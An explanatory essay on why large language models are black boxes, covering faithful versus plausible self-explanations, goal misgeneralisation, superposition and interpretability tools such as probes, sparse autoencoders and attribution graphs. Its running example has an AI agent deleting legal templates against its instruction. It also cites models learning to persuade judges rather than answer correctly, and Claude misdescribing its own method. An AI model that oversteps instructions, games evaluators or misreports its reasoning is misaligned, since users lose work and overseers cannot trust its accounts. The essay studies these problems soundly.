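# The black-box problem in large AI models: can asking for explanations solve it, or does it add a second opaque system?

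## What makes a model a black box when every number in it can be read?

The black-box problem in artificial intelligence is the difficulty of finding out why a neural network produced a particular output, even for people who can read every number inside it. The problem affects large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. One proposed remedy is to ask the model, or a second model, to explain the reasons in words. But a neural network also produces that explanation, and someone who could not work out why the original model gave its output has no obvious way to work out why a model gave that explanation.

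Suppose a company gives a language model access to its file server and tells it to free some disk space. The model deletes several hundred old backups. It also deletes a file named tmpl_contracts, which holds the contract templates that the legal department uses every day. The company runs the model on its own machines, so it has every number in the network and a log of every command, and it can rerun the episode as often as it likes. Its engineers can examine all of this and still be unable to explain why the model deleted the templates.

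With an ordinary clean-up script, they could have opened the file and found the line that deletes anything older than ninety days. That line is a labelled reason, a stored statement of what an action is for, which the system uses to choose the action. The language model contains no such line to look up.

### Weights, activations and tokens

A language model takes in and outputs tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes on a new list. The multipliers, and some constants that the layer adds, are called weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The lists that the layers compute are called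 activations. There is one list for each layer at each position in the text, and its values depend on the input.

A network small enough to work by hand makes this concrete. Let x₁ be 1 if a file exists on disk A and 0 if it does not, and let x₂ be the same for disk B. A middle layer computes two numbers, and the output y combines them:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

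If neither disk has the file, h₁, h₂ and y are all 0. If one disk has it, h₁ is 1, h₂ is 0 and y is 1. If both have it, h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0. So the output is 1 when exactly one disk has the file and 0 otherwise, and a backup program could use it to find files that need copying. The pair (h₁, h₂) is the activation of the middle layer. The weights are eight numbers (four 1s, the constants 0 and −1, and the final 1 and −2), and none of them is labelled "needs copying".

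A reader can work out that h₁ counts the copies and that h₂ is above zero only when both disks have one. "Both disks have a copy" is a feature, meaning a property that a pattern in the activations represents. But the reader can work this out only because they know what x₁ and x₂ represent and there are just four cases to try. If the inputs were instead the positions of two switches on a staircase, the same eight numbers would compute whether the lamp is on. A large language model has billions of weights, and nobody assigned meanings to its inner numbers beforehand. Most of its features also don't correspond to single neurons, because the network stores more features than it has neurons.

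The last layer of a language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A small program picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. The model produced the command that deleted the templates this way, one token at a time, and it would produce any later sentence about the deletion the same way. Each output token becomes input to the next step, so the text a model writes can affect what it does later but not what it has already done.

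### Secret, too large, or unread

People call a system a black box for at least three reasons, and the remedies differ. Sometimes the owner keeps the system secret. A lender may refuse to publish its scoring formula, for example, and the remedy is disclosure. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which argues for using models that people can understand from the start, counts both proprietary systems and functions "too complicated for any human to comprehend" as black boxes. It places most deep learning models in the second group.

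"Too complicated" covers two different problems, though, and the first is size. A decision tree, which is a long set of nested yes-or-no rules, could have a million possible endings, too many for anyone to hold in mind. Yet if the tree is well balanced, about twenty questions lead to any one ending, and an engineer could read off the twenty answers that led to the templates being deleted: older than ninety days, not on the protected list, and so on. The tree is too large to understand as a whole, but a single decision can still be explained. The data behind a model can be too large in the same way. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, estimated that a thousand people reading eight hours a day would take nearly four years to read the training text of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020.

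The other problem is knowing what the numbers mean. Each output of a neural network depends on an enormous number of weights at once, and no single weight means anything in particular on its own, so there is no short series of plain questions to follow. An engineer can print out every multiplication that led to the deletion and check that the arithmetic is right without learning anything about the templates. From here on, "black box" means a system whose numbers can be read but whose meaning is unknown. This is the problem that asking for explanations is supposed to address.

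Sarkar argues that weights and activations are neither sufficient nor necessary for an explanation. The case that they are not sufficient is strong. Physicists know the equations for three bodies moving under gravity but have no general formula for where the bodies will be. To show that they are not necessary, he points to the equations of fluid flow, which predict a fluid's motion well while ignoring its particles. That comparison is a little weaker than it seems, because people trust the fluid equations after checking them many times against real fluids. An explanation that skips a network's inner numbers needs its own check. Reading the numbers more closely may not help much either. Gim argues in *Explaining What Machine Learning Learns through Explainable AI* that many existing methods make a network's computation more visible but leave what it has learned largely unresolved.

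### Cause, justification, and the reason for which

When the engineers ask why, they may want a justification rather than a cause. Sarkar gives the example of a mother who asks her child "Why did you do this?" after he has eaten his brother's dessert. "Because I was hungry" is a valid cause, but she wants him to justify himself given the arrangement that each child would have one dessert.

The company's question is ambiguous in the same way. An answer could give a cause, meaning something that brought the deletion about. The complete list of multiplications is a cause, but much shorter answers can also give one. The philosopher Donald Davidson pointed out that a person can be certain that a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. An answer could instead give a justification, which is a consideration that counts in favour of the deletion,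 whether or not it played any part. Or it could give the reason for which the deletion happened, which is the consideration in its favour that the system actually acted on.

The reason that justifies an act can easily differ from the reason someone did it, even when the act is a good one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) imagines a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax is justified because it will reduce child obesity. But the minister is corrupt and introduces it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, though she would presumably cite obesity if asked.

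Davidson's own version, from 1963, is more demanding. In the paper that opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Davidson argued that a person can have a reason for an action and perform the action without acting for that reason. He was responding to a group of philosophers who held that giving a reason explains an act by fitting it into a familiar pattern. In one of their examples, a driver approaching a turn raises his arm. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how one signals, so the movement makes sense as a signal. Davidson replied that this shows only that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, not that he raised it for that reason. The driver could have been waving to a friend. Davidson held that the driver raised his arm because of the reason only if the reason caused him to raise it.

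Philosophers still dispute parts of Davidson's account, but the distinction between having a reason and acting on it holds either way. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, observes that Davidson's main argument for the causal view is that nobody has a real alternative to it. Speaks also repeats a case from Davidson's later work in which a reason causes a movement but the person does not act for that reason. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens and the man falls. The climber's wish caused the fall, but he did not let go for that reason, or for any reason. Davidson also took reasons to be mental states, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now describes as a minority view.

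The same point applies to language models, whether or not they have beliefs or wants. The disk was nearly full, and the template file was two years old. Both facts were in the text that the model processed, and both count in favour of deleting something, but this doesn't show that either fact influenced the command. An explanation that cites them makes the command look sensible, as the signalling story does for the driver's act, without showing that the model issued it because of them.

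People can also be wrong about why they acted. Davidson describes someone who poisons a man while wanting both to spare him pain and to have him out of the way, and who may be mistaken about which wish led to the poisoning. Davidson thought such errors were occasional and that people usually know their own reasons without needing evidence. It is an open question whether a language model's account of its reasons deserves the same trust, and the fluency of the account doesn't help answer it.

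### Plausible and faithful

Researchers who study explanations of AI systems distinguish between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, whether or not it is true of the model. It is faithful if it identifies what produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), uses the terms in roughly this way and argues that the explanations language models give of themselves are highly plausible but questionably faithful.

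The deleted templates illustrate how an explanation can have either property without the other. Suppose the engineers rebuild the server and run the model again with small changes. The model still deletes the file when they make it newer, and again when they clear most of the disk, but it keeps the file when they only rename it contracts_master. The explanation "the file was old and the disk was nearly full" is then plausible but unfaithful. The explanation "its name began with the letters tmp, like the names of many temporary files" is faithful, at least as far as these tests show, but a manager in the legal department might well find it implausible.

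If the company accepts the explanation about age, it will protect old files from deletion but lose the next recent file whose name starts with tmp. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. They also report studies in which people often found a model's explanation persuasive even though the model's answer was wrong. Plausibility, they note, depends on the reader. For example, a medical explanation full of technical terms may convince a layperson, while a doctor spots the flaw. A developer therefore learns something about the audience from a high plausibility score, but very little about the network. Researchers disagree about how to measure faithfulness, and renaming a file is only one simple test.

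A faithful explanation can still be incomplete. The explanation about the letters tmp leaves out how the layers detected them and why training made them matter. Sarkar compares explanation to compression that loses detail, because anything short of the full listing of numbers that the engineers had at the start omits something.

### Who explains, and when

Of the three kinds of explainer available, the most convenient is the model itself. An engineer types "Why did you delete tmpl_contracts?" and the model generates a self-explanation by the same token-by-token process that generated the delete command.

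A simple tool can do the job instead. The doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes several. Some remove or mask a piece of the input, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. Another, LIME, fits a small, readable model to the large model's behaviour near one input. The great merit of these tools is that people can understand them completely, but they can miss how parts of the input work together. In the little network above, the output is 0 when a file exists on both disks, and blanking out disk A raises it to 1. If disk B had been empty, blanking out disk A would have lowered the output from 1 to 0. No single score for disk A captures this, because its effect depends on disk B. Sun notes the same weakness in methods that score the words of a text one by one.

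The remaining option is a second model, which may receive only the first model's inputs and outputs or its activations as well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* notes that an "explanation" in machine learning is most commonly a separate model that is supposed to copy most of what the black box does. Matching the black box's behaviour is only weak evidence that the second model gives the right reasons for it. For example, a second model with the rule "delete whatever is older than ninety days" would agree with the company's model on nearly every file, because nearly all the temporary files on the server are old, but it would still be wrong about why the templates were deleted. When the second model is itself a large neural network, its weights are as hard to interpret as those of the first.

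Any of these explainers can be run after the model has acted, when the explanation can no longer affect what happened. A model can also write out a plan or a line of reasoning before it acts, which researchers call a chain of thought. That text becomes part of the input for the command that follows, so it could help cause the command. Asking for it also changes the situation being studied. Herrewijnen and colleagues point to evidence that asking a model to explain its predictions changes how accurate they are, so a model told to give its reasons first may delete different files from one told only to free some space.

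## Why does training leave no labelled goals or reasons in the model?

Programmers have long written software that keeps its goals as separate, readable items. Suppose the company that lost its contract templates had used a planner, a program that searches for a series of actions leading to a stated goal. A programmer sets the goal, free_space ≥ 200 GB, and lists the available actions with their effects. For instance, deleting any one of last year's backups frees 40 GB. The planner calculates that the disk, with 110 GB free, is 90 GB short, and searches for deletions that make up the difference. It records each deletion in the plan alongside the goal it serves.

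An engineer who wants to know why a backup is gone can read that record, and she can check it by changing the 200 to 150. The planner is then only 40 GB short and deletes one backup instead of three. The variable is a label people can read, and it also controls what the program does.

### A program that printed its reasons

MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, could answer the question "why" from the same kind of record. Its medical knowledge was a set of if-then rules. Under Rule 009, for example, if an organism is gram-negative (it loses the dye in a standard laboratory test) and round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a strength of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism, by looking for rules that could achieve it. Any unknown fact in a rule's conditions became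 a new goal, which MYCIN pursued by trying further rules or asking the doctor. It recorded all these goals, and the rules it had tried for each, in what was called the history tree.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce part of a MYCIN session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a revised version of a 1977 paper. The program's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category. It then lists three facts already established about the organism and prints Rule 037: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the organism probably belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one goal and prints the rule that uses the category to find the organism's identity. The doctor can also ask how the program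 established a fact. The answer for the dye test result is "You said so", with the number of the question.

The programmers had built all the rules from about 60 basic components and written an English template for each component. To answer WHY, the program looked up its current goal in the history tree, found the rule that linked it to the goal above, and translated that rule. The doctor therefore read a translation of the rule that had made the program ask its question. A programmer could have written a bad template, but anyone could have caught the mistake by comparing the English with the code.

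MYCIN's answers were faithful but not very deep. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, William Clancey pointed out that the rules condensed models of disease that the program did not contain, and that only those models could justify the rules. Rule 037, for example, explains why MYCIN asked about the hospital, but not why people catch different bacteria there. Clancey also recalled labelling his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows" and later thinking it should have said "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know." The rules were readable because people had written them in terms that people already used, whereas nobody writes the rules of a language model.

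### What a training step changes

A language model starts with weights that are mostly random numbers. In the first and longest stage of training, the model receives passages of text and, at each position, outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next:

L = −Σ log p(correct token)

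If the model assigns the correct next two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, the loss over the two is 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30 (with natural logarithms). If it assigns both a probability of 1, the loss is zero.

The training program next works out, for every weight w, how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. This slope is the gradient, and the program moves each weight a little way in the opposite direction:

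w ← w − η × (slope of L with respect to w)

The number η, called the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

The small backup network described earlier shows what a training step does. It computed y = h₁ − 2h₂, and y was 1 when exactly one of two disks held a file. Suppose training has so far brought the last weight to −1.9 instead of −2. The training program presents a file on both disks, so h₁ is 2, h₂ is 1 and y is 0.1, when it should be 0. If the loss is the squared error, its slope for this weight is 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight moves to −1.92 and y falls to 0.08. After twenty such steps, the weight is within 0.002 of −2.

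The people training this network wanted it to find files that need copying. That aim determined which output counted as correct, and therefore the direction and size of every step. But each step changed only a number, so training left just the −2, with no record of its purpose.

Developers usually go on to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The model produces a whole answer or a whole series of commands, and a person or a program gives the result a score called a reward. In the simplest version, the update is

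w ← w + η × R × (slope of log p(attempt) with respect to w)

where R is the reward and p(attempt) is the probability that the model gave to everything it wrote in that attempt. Suppose the task is to clear space on a practice server, and the reward is 1 if the model frees enough space without losing anything important and 0 otherwise. One successful attempt contains forty commands, of which ten did nothing useful. The same R multiplies the terms for all forty, so the update pushes towards all of them. Over many attempts the useless commands tend to average out, but a habit that goes along with success every time does not. The developers may have had careful reasons for giving that attempt a 1, but only the 1 enters the calculation.

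### When two goals earn the same score

Because training adjusts behaviour through scores, it can't distinguish between goals that earn the same score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin in a game. The coin was in the same place in every training level. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. "Collect the coin" and "go to that spot" had earned the same rewards, so the rewards gave no reason to expect the agent to learn one rather than the other. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its trainers scored it on.

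*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same set of best policies in every variation of the environment used for training, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The practice servers could be ambiguous in this way. If all the junk files on them, and no other files, had names beginning with tmp, then "delete junk" and "delete whatever begins with tmp" required the same deletions. The two objectives would require different deletions on a server with a file called tmpl_contracts that isn't junk.

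The same paper discusses Richens and Everitt's proof that a robustly capable agent must have learned how causes and effects work in its environment. The proof takes the agent's objective as given. So training may force a model to learn how file servers work without determining what it will use that knowledge to do.

Misgeneralisation can happen even if the two goals differ on some training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that it is possible whenever training only approximately maximises the average reward. Suppose the coin is somewhere else in one level out of a thousand. An agent that always goes to the usual spot still gets 99.9 percent of the highest possible average, so correcting this would barely raise the average. The paper's alternative is to minimise the maximum regret, which is the largest gap on any level between the best achievable reward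 and the reward the agent got. On the level where the coin has moved, the regret is the full value of the coin, however rare that level is. In experiments in simple grid worlds, training on randomly varied levels produced misgeneralisation. Methods that use regret to choose the levels were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

These results don't show how often large language models misgeneralise, because the theorem is about what can happen and the agents in the experiments were tiny by comparison. But the argument applies at any size, since it depends only on the fact that the score is all the information training uses.

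Even a model that pursued exactly what it was scored on could disappoint its developers, because they may have scored the wrong thing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers learned to persuade the people judging them that an answer was right, but didn't get better at finding right answers. An engineer who reads the training program would find out what the developers rewarded, but not what the model learned from it.

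Researchers therefore try to infer from a model's behaviour what it learned in training. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) includes a prompt that shows a language model samples of another model's responses from successive points in training and asks which objectives the second model appears to be optimising. One example answer is "Increase specificity of details in response". A steady trend towards more specific answers is useful evidence, but more than one objective could produce it. Training might have rewarded detail itself, or whatever impressed the evaluators.

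### Three features in two neurons

Training sometimes gives a neuron a meaning that people can work out and write down afterwards. A neuron here is one position in a layer's list of numbers, such as h₁ in the backup network. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point to neurons in image networks that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but they write that such neurons seem to be rare in large language models.

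More often, a feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, which is a pattern of values across many neurons. Researchers call this a distributed representation. For example, some models represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a result close to the list for "queen". The difference between male and female is spread over the whole list.

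Directions also allow a network to store more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. Suppose two neurons have to store three features of a file: that it is old, that its name begins with tmp, and that it is a legal document. The network gives each feature a direction of length 1, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

old = (1, 0)

tmp = (−0.5, 0.87)

legal = (−0.5, −0.87)

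If a file is old and has neither of the other features, the activation is (1, 0). To read out a feature, the next layer multiplies the activation by that feature's direction, entry by entry, and adds the results. This gives 1 for old and −0.5 for both tmp and legal. The layer then sets negative values to zero, which leaves the correct values of 1, 0 and 0, even though the three features share two neurons.

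If the file is old and its name begins with tmp, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87). The readouts are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which become 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The output shows the right two features, but each at only half strength. If the file has all three features, as tmpl_contracts does, the directions cancel to (0, 0) and all three readouts are 0.

In matrix form, the whole calculation is x′ = max(0, WᵀWx + b). Here x lists the true features, the columns of W are the three directions, and b is a list of constants, all zero in this example. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks of this form.

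Neither neuron in the example has a label, and it is hard to think of one that would fit. The first neuron is at −0.5 when the file's name begins with tmp and also when the file is a legal document, so an engineer who looks only at that neuron can't tell the two apart. She has to look at both neurons together and know the three directions. In a real network, nobody tells her the directions or even how many there are.

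The loss alone can push a network into this arrangement. Suppose each feature is present in 1 percent of files, independently of the others. Two neurons could store two of the features perfectly and drop the third, for an average squared error of 0.01 per file. The 120-degree arrangement makes errors only when features occur together, so its average error is about 0.00015, some 66 times smaller. But if each feature is present in half of all files, features often occur together, and the arrangement's average error rises to about 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.5 from dropping a feature.

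Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern in networks they trained. With five features and two neurons, a network whose features were usually active stored the two most important and ignored the rest. In networks with twenty features and five neurons, features began to share space as they became rarer. The least important features shared first, initially in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. The researchers warned that it was "very unclear" how much of this carries over to real networks, and others challenged the superposition account in 2026. Even without superposition, a distributed representation is hard to read because the engineer still has to find the right directions among endless possible ones.

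### The queen that comes out early

A goal can lack a label and still be a good guide to what a system will do. Philosophers distinguish between explicit and implicit representation. A system represents something explicitly if it contains a separate item with that meaning, which other parts of the system can look up and use. The planner's goal variable and MYCIN's Rule 037 are both explicit. A system represents something implicitly if it contains no such item but is built so that it reliably behaves in line with that content.

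The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the classic example in *Brainstorms* (1978). The designer of a chess program had criticised a rival program by telling him, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." This was useful to know, because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett remarked that the rival program contained many levels of explicit representation, but that nothing in them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

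Dennett didn't explain where the habit came from, but a simple scoring rule could produce one like it. Suppose a chess program scores a position partly by the number of squares its pieces can move to. After both players have opened by moving the king's pawn forward two squares, White's queen can move to four squares. From h5, on the edge of the board, it could move to thirteen. So the program brings its queen out, and the only relevant thing in its code is a rule for counting squares. A programmer could print that rule, as MYCIN printed its own, and it would be a true account of the move. But the tendency that helps an opponent isn't written in any line of the code. It comes from the counting rule combined with the way queens move and the program's failure to look far enough ahead.

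Dennett was arguing against Jerry Fodor, who held that people think in an inner language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this view, someone who believes or wants something has an inner symbol with that meaning. Dennett replied that his readers had all believed for years that wild zebras don't wear overcoats, though the thought had probably never occurred to them. It is hard to believe that each of them had stored a sentence about zebras and overcoats.

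Fodor had good arguments too. People can understand any number of sentences they have never heard, and anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. Both abilities make sense if thoughts consist of reusable parts. But reusable parts don't require a separate stored item for every belief and goal, and Dennett allowed that thinking might turn out to need some inner symbols. So a language model may well have goals that nobody can look up, and researchers have reported finding unlabelled plans inside models.

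Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that a network's standing goals would be in its weights, and the goals active at a given moment would be in its activations. He uses "goal" in a sense that doesn't require a mind, so even a thermostat plausibly has the goal of reaching 70 degrees.

Chalmers also explains why a complete list of features would not be enough. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole proposition could be a goal, a belief or only a supposition. The engineers might find that the directions for "legal document" and "delete" were both active just before the model deleted the templates, but they would still have to find out whether the model was treating legal documents as something to delete or to spare.

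### Isn't the system prompt a stated goal?

One objection is that language models do have goals in plain English. The company that runs a model usually gives it a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the user's request. Some developers also publish the principles they want their models to follow and use them in training. A model whose system prompt reads "Free disk space, but never delete a file that someone has opened in the last ninety days" seems to have a labelled goal.

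A system prompt resembles a labelled reason in some ways. It is explicit, and anyone with access can read it. Because it is part of the input, it can affect every token the model produces, and changing it often changes what the model does. But a labelled reason also has to be what the system uses to choose the action. MYCIN's programmers wrote the part of the program that applied the rules, so they knew what a rule would do once its conditions were met. A language model has no hand-written part that applies system prompts. It processes the prompt with the same weights as the rest of its input, and the prompt's influence on a particular command depends on what training did to those weights.

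The instruction in the example was in the model's input, but it didn't govern the command that deleted tmpl_contracts. The legal department opened those templates every day, so deleting them broke the instruction. Compliance doesn't show that an instruction governed the model's behaviour either. If the model deletes only old backups, it may be following the ninety-day rule, or it may be doing what it would have done anyway. The engineers can test this by running the model again without the rule, and again with a limit of ten days. If the deletions stay the same each time, the rule made no difference to them. An instruction can also govern only part of a task. For example, it may cause the model to delete files while something else determines which files it deletes.

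Chalmers's distinction between beliefs and goals also applies to system prompts. A system prompt gives the model evidence of what the operator wants. The model could represent this correctly and use it to predict what the operator will check, without adopting the operator's goal. Even if the model does adopt the stated goal, the wording may not capture what the operator meant, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes for goals that users and developers give to models.

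Developers can include their published principles in the training text or use them to score the model's responses, but either way the principles affect the model through small changes to its weights, like everything else in training. Unless someone also puts the document in the input, the model has no copy to consult when it acts. It may be able to recite the principles word for word and still not follow them, because training can produce one behaviour without the other.

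An instruction given during training can have the opposite effect to the one its wording suggests. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompting a model to show a trait during training can suppress that trait when the model is later used.

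## Can goals and plans be found inside the model without labels?

An engineer can read a feature out of a model without labels if she can find its direction in the activations. Researchers have several tools for finding these directions, and have used them to show that a Claude model picked the last word of a line of verse before writing the line. Showing that a model has a goal takes more evidence than this. The tools also produce numbers, which a person or another model has to put into words.

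### Looking for one property at a time

A probe is a small classifier that people train to detect one property in a model's activations. Suppose the company's engineers want to know whether their model registers that a file is a legal document. They run the model on a thousand files, half of them legal, and record the activation a at one layer each time. They then fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that

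p = 1 / (1 + e^−s), where s = w·a + b

is close to 1 for the legal files and close to 0 for the rest. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results.) The language model's own weights stay as they were.

In the two-neuron arrangement, the direction for "legal" was (−0.5, −0.87). A fitted probe might have weights four times that and a constant of −2. For a file that is only a legal document, s is 2 and p is 0.88. For a file that is only old, or whose name only begins with tmp, s is −4 and p is 0.02, so the probe separates these cases well. But tmpl_contracts had all three features, so its activation was (0, 0) and its p is 0.12. The probe fails on the one file the company cares about because the activation no longer holds the information that the file is a legal document. Real layers have thousands of neurons, and features rarely cancel so neatly, but a probe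 still can't recover information that the layer has lost.

A probe can also find only what somebody thought to look for. The engineers who trained a probe to detect legal documents would learn nothing from it about the letters "tmp". And if every legal file in their training set had "contract" in its name, the probe might have learned to detect that word instead.

Even a perfectly accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information. The model's activations may encode that a file is a legal document without this affecting its decision to delete the file. To test whether it does, the engineers have to shift the activation along the probe's direction, let the model continue, and see whether it issues a different command.

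### Splitting an activation into parts

Researchers often don't know which properties to look for, and studying neurons one at a time seemed unpromising for years. Anthropic (2023), the company that makes the Claude models, described a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. If single neurons mix unrelated things, the next idea is to look for units that don't.

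A sparse autoencoder is a simple network that does this search. It turns an activation a into a much longer list f, most of whose entries are zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = max(0, Ea + c)

â = Df + d

The columns of D are the dictionary, one direction per feature, and E, c and d are further weights. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

|a − â|² + λ Σ fᵢ

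The first term, the reconstruction error, measures how far the rebuilt activation â is from the real one. The second penalises active entries, with λ setting how heavily, and neither term requires labelled examples.

Suppose a dictionary has the three directions from before and λ is 0.2. An old file has the activation (1, 0). Setting the entry for "old" to 1 would rebuild this exactly, with a penalty of 0.2. Setting it to 0.9 leaves a squared error of 0.01 and a penalty of 0.18, for a total of 0.19, so the autoencoder does slightly better by getting the activation slightly wrong. The penalty can also change what counts as a feature. An old file whose name begins with tmp has the activation (0.5, 0.87), the sum of the "old" and "tmp" directions, and using both entries gives a penalty of about 0.4. If the dictionary had room for a separate entry in that combined direction, using it alone would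 give a penalty of only about 0.2. Training would then favour a feature for "old temporary file", and an engineer who read the list might conclude that the model had a special concept for such files, even though the feature came from the penalty.

In 2024, Anthropic trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with a dictionary of about 34 million features. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations, so up to 35 percent could be unexplained, and that part may be important. The method also assumes that features are directions and that the model stores them in superposition. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues that such assumptions are probably true only in their weak forms. This matters for the safety strategy of listing every feature in a model and checking whether each is safe, because even a complete list could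 miss anything the model does that can't be reduced to features.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, the usual quality scores were about as high as for properly trained models. Text has structure of its own, and a random network preserves some of it. A readable feature therefore isn't enough to show that the model learned a concept, let alone that it uses one. *Methodological disaster zone* points out that sparse autoencoders have also done worse than simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in models and steering models with them.

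### Tracing how one feature leads to another

A list of active features doesn't show how they led to the output. An attribution graph is an attempt to show this for a single prompt. To build one, researchers first train a stand-in to imitate the output of the part of each layer that contains the neurons. The stand-in has many more features than the original has neurons, but only a few are active at once. In Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, which tried the method on OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, the stand-in had 49,152 features in each of twelve layers, sixteen times the number of neurons it replaced.

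The researchers then run the prompt and calculate each active feature's contribution to each later one by multiplying its activation by the strength of the connection. Suppose that in the file-server episode a feature for "temporary file" reached 1.3. A feature for names beginning with tmp was active at 0.8 and had a connection strength of 1.5, so it contributed 1.2. A feature for shared folders contributed −0.3, which brings the total to 0.9. The remaining 0.4 is error, the difference between what the stand-in computed and what the real model did. The method adds the error to the graph as a separate item, so the sums always come out right, even if most of the total is error and nobody knows what that error stands for.

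The graph also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that controls how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. Anthropic's method copies these amounts from the original run and treats them as fixed. A graph could therefore show that information about the file's name reached the delete command, without showing why the model drew on the name rather than the instruction about recently opened files.

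The work is also slow. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it had tried. Because of these limits, a graph provides hypotheses about the real model. Researchers can test a hypothesis by changing the real model's activations and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

### The rabbit before the rhyme

In the best-known test of this kind, Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024, the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude's second line ended with "a starving rabbit".

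A model that produces one token at a time could write a rhyming couplet in two ways. It could write the second line without choosing an ending and look for a rhyme at the last word, or it could pick the rhyme first and write towards it. Anthropic found that Claude did plan ahead, after setting out to show that it didn't. Features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before Claude had written any of the second. Later steps can draw on the activations at earlier positions, so Claude could use "rabbit" to shape the second line before writing the word.

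Claude might have been representing rabbits only because the line mentioned a carrot. To test this, the researchers subtracted the "rabbit" pattern from the activations at that point and let Claude continue. It wrote a line ending in "habit", which also rhymes. When they put in the pattern for "green" instead, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", which didn't rhyme. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI microscope reveals how Claude plans ahead when generating poetry* calls the result an entirely different poem. That overstates it a little, since the first line stayed the same, but the words leading up to the ending did change to suit it.

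This is strong evidence because the researchers intervened on Claude itself. If they had only had the graph, a critic could have said that the plan belonged to the stand-in. The test also didn't depend on anything Claude said about its own writing. This matters because the same research found that Claude described a different method of addition from the one it had used. The experiment can't show how often Claude plans in other kinds of text, where researchers can't use a rhyme to work out which word to look for.

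### When would a plan amount to a goal?

Claude represented a word in advance, and that word influenced what it wrote next. People usually expect more than this from a goal: it should persist when circumstances change, direct different means to the same end, and change behaviour when it is changed.

The couplet does best on the last of these, because changing the represented word changed the line. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found something similar without a trained dictionary. They steered models with the outputs of single neurons, and this worked about as well as methods that need training. But steering alone is weak evidence of a goal, because amplifying a sadness feature enough will produce sad text from a model that had no aim of being sad. The evidence is stronger when researchers remove a state that was already active and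 the behaviour it was supposed to explain disappears.

Using different means to the same end is a better sign of a goal. If the company's model couldn't delete files and moved them to another disk instead, that would be some reason to think it was pursuing free space. If it just kept repeating the delete command, there might be no further goal behind the deleting. The couplet gives a mixed result on this test. When the researchers removed "rabbit", Claude still reached a rhyme with "habit", so the rhyme may have been the end and "rabbit" one means to it. But when they put in "green", Claude wrote towards "green" and lost the rhyme. It seems that once a word was in place, it could direct the line whether or not it rhymed. The experiment identified the chosen word, but not whatever made Claude look for a rhyme.

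A simple follow-up would be to keep "rabbit" in place, force the second line to begin in several different ways, and see whether Claude still ends each version with "rabbit".

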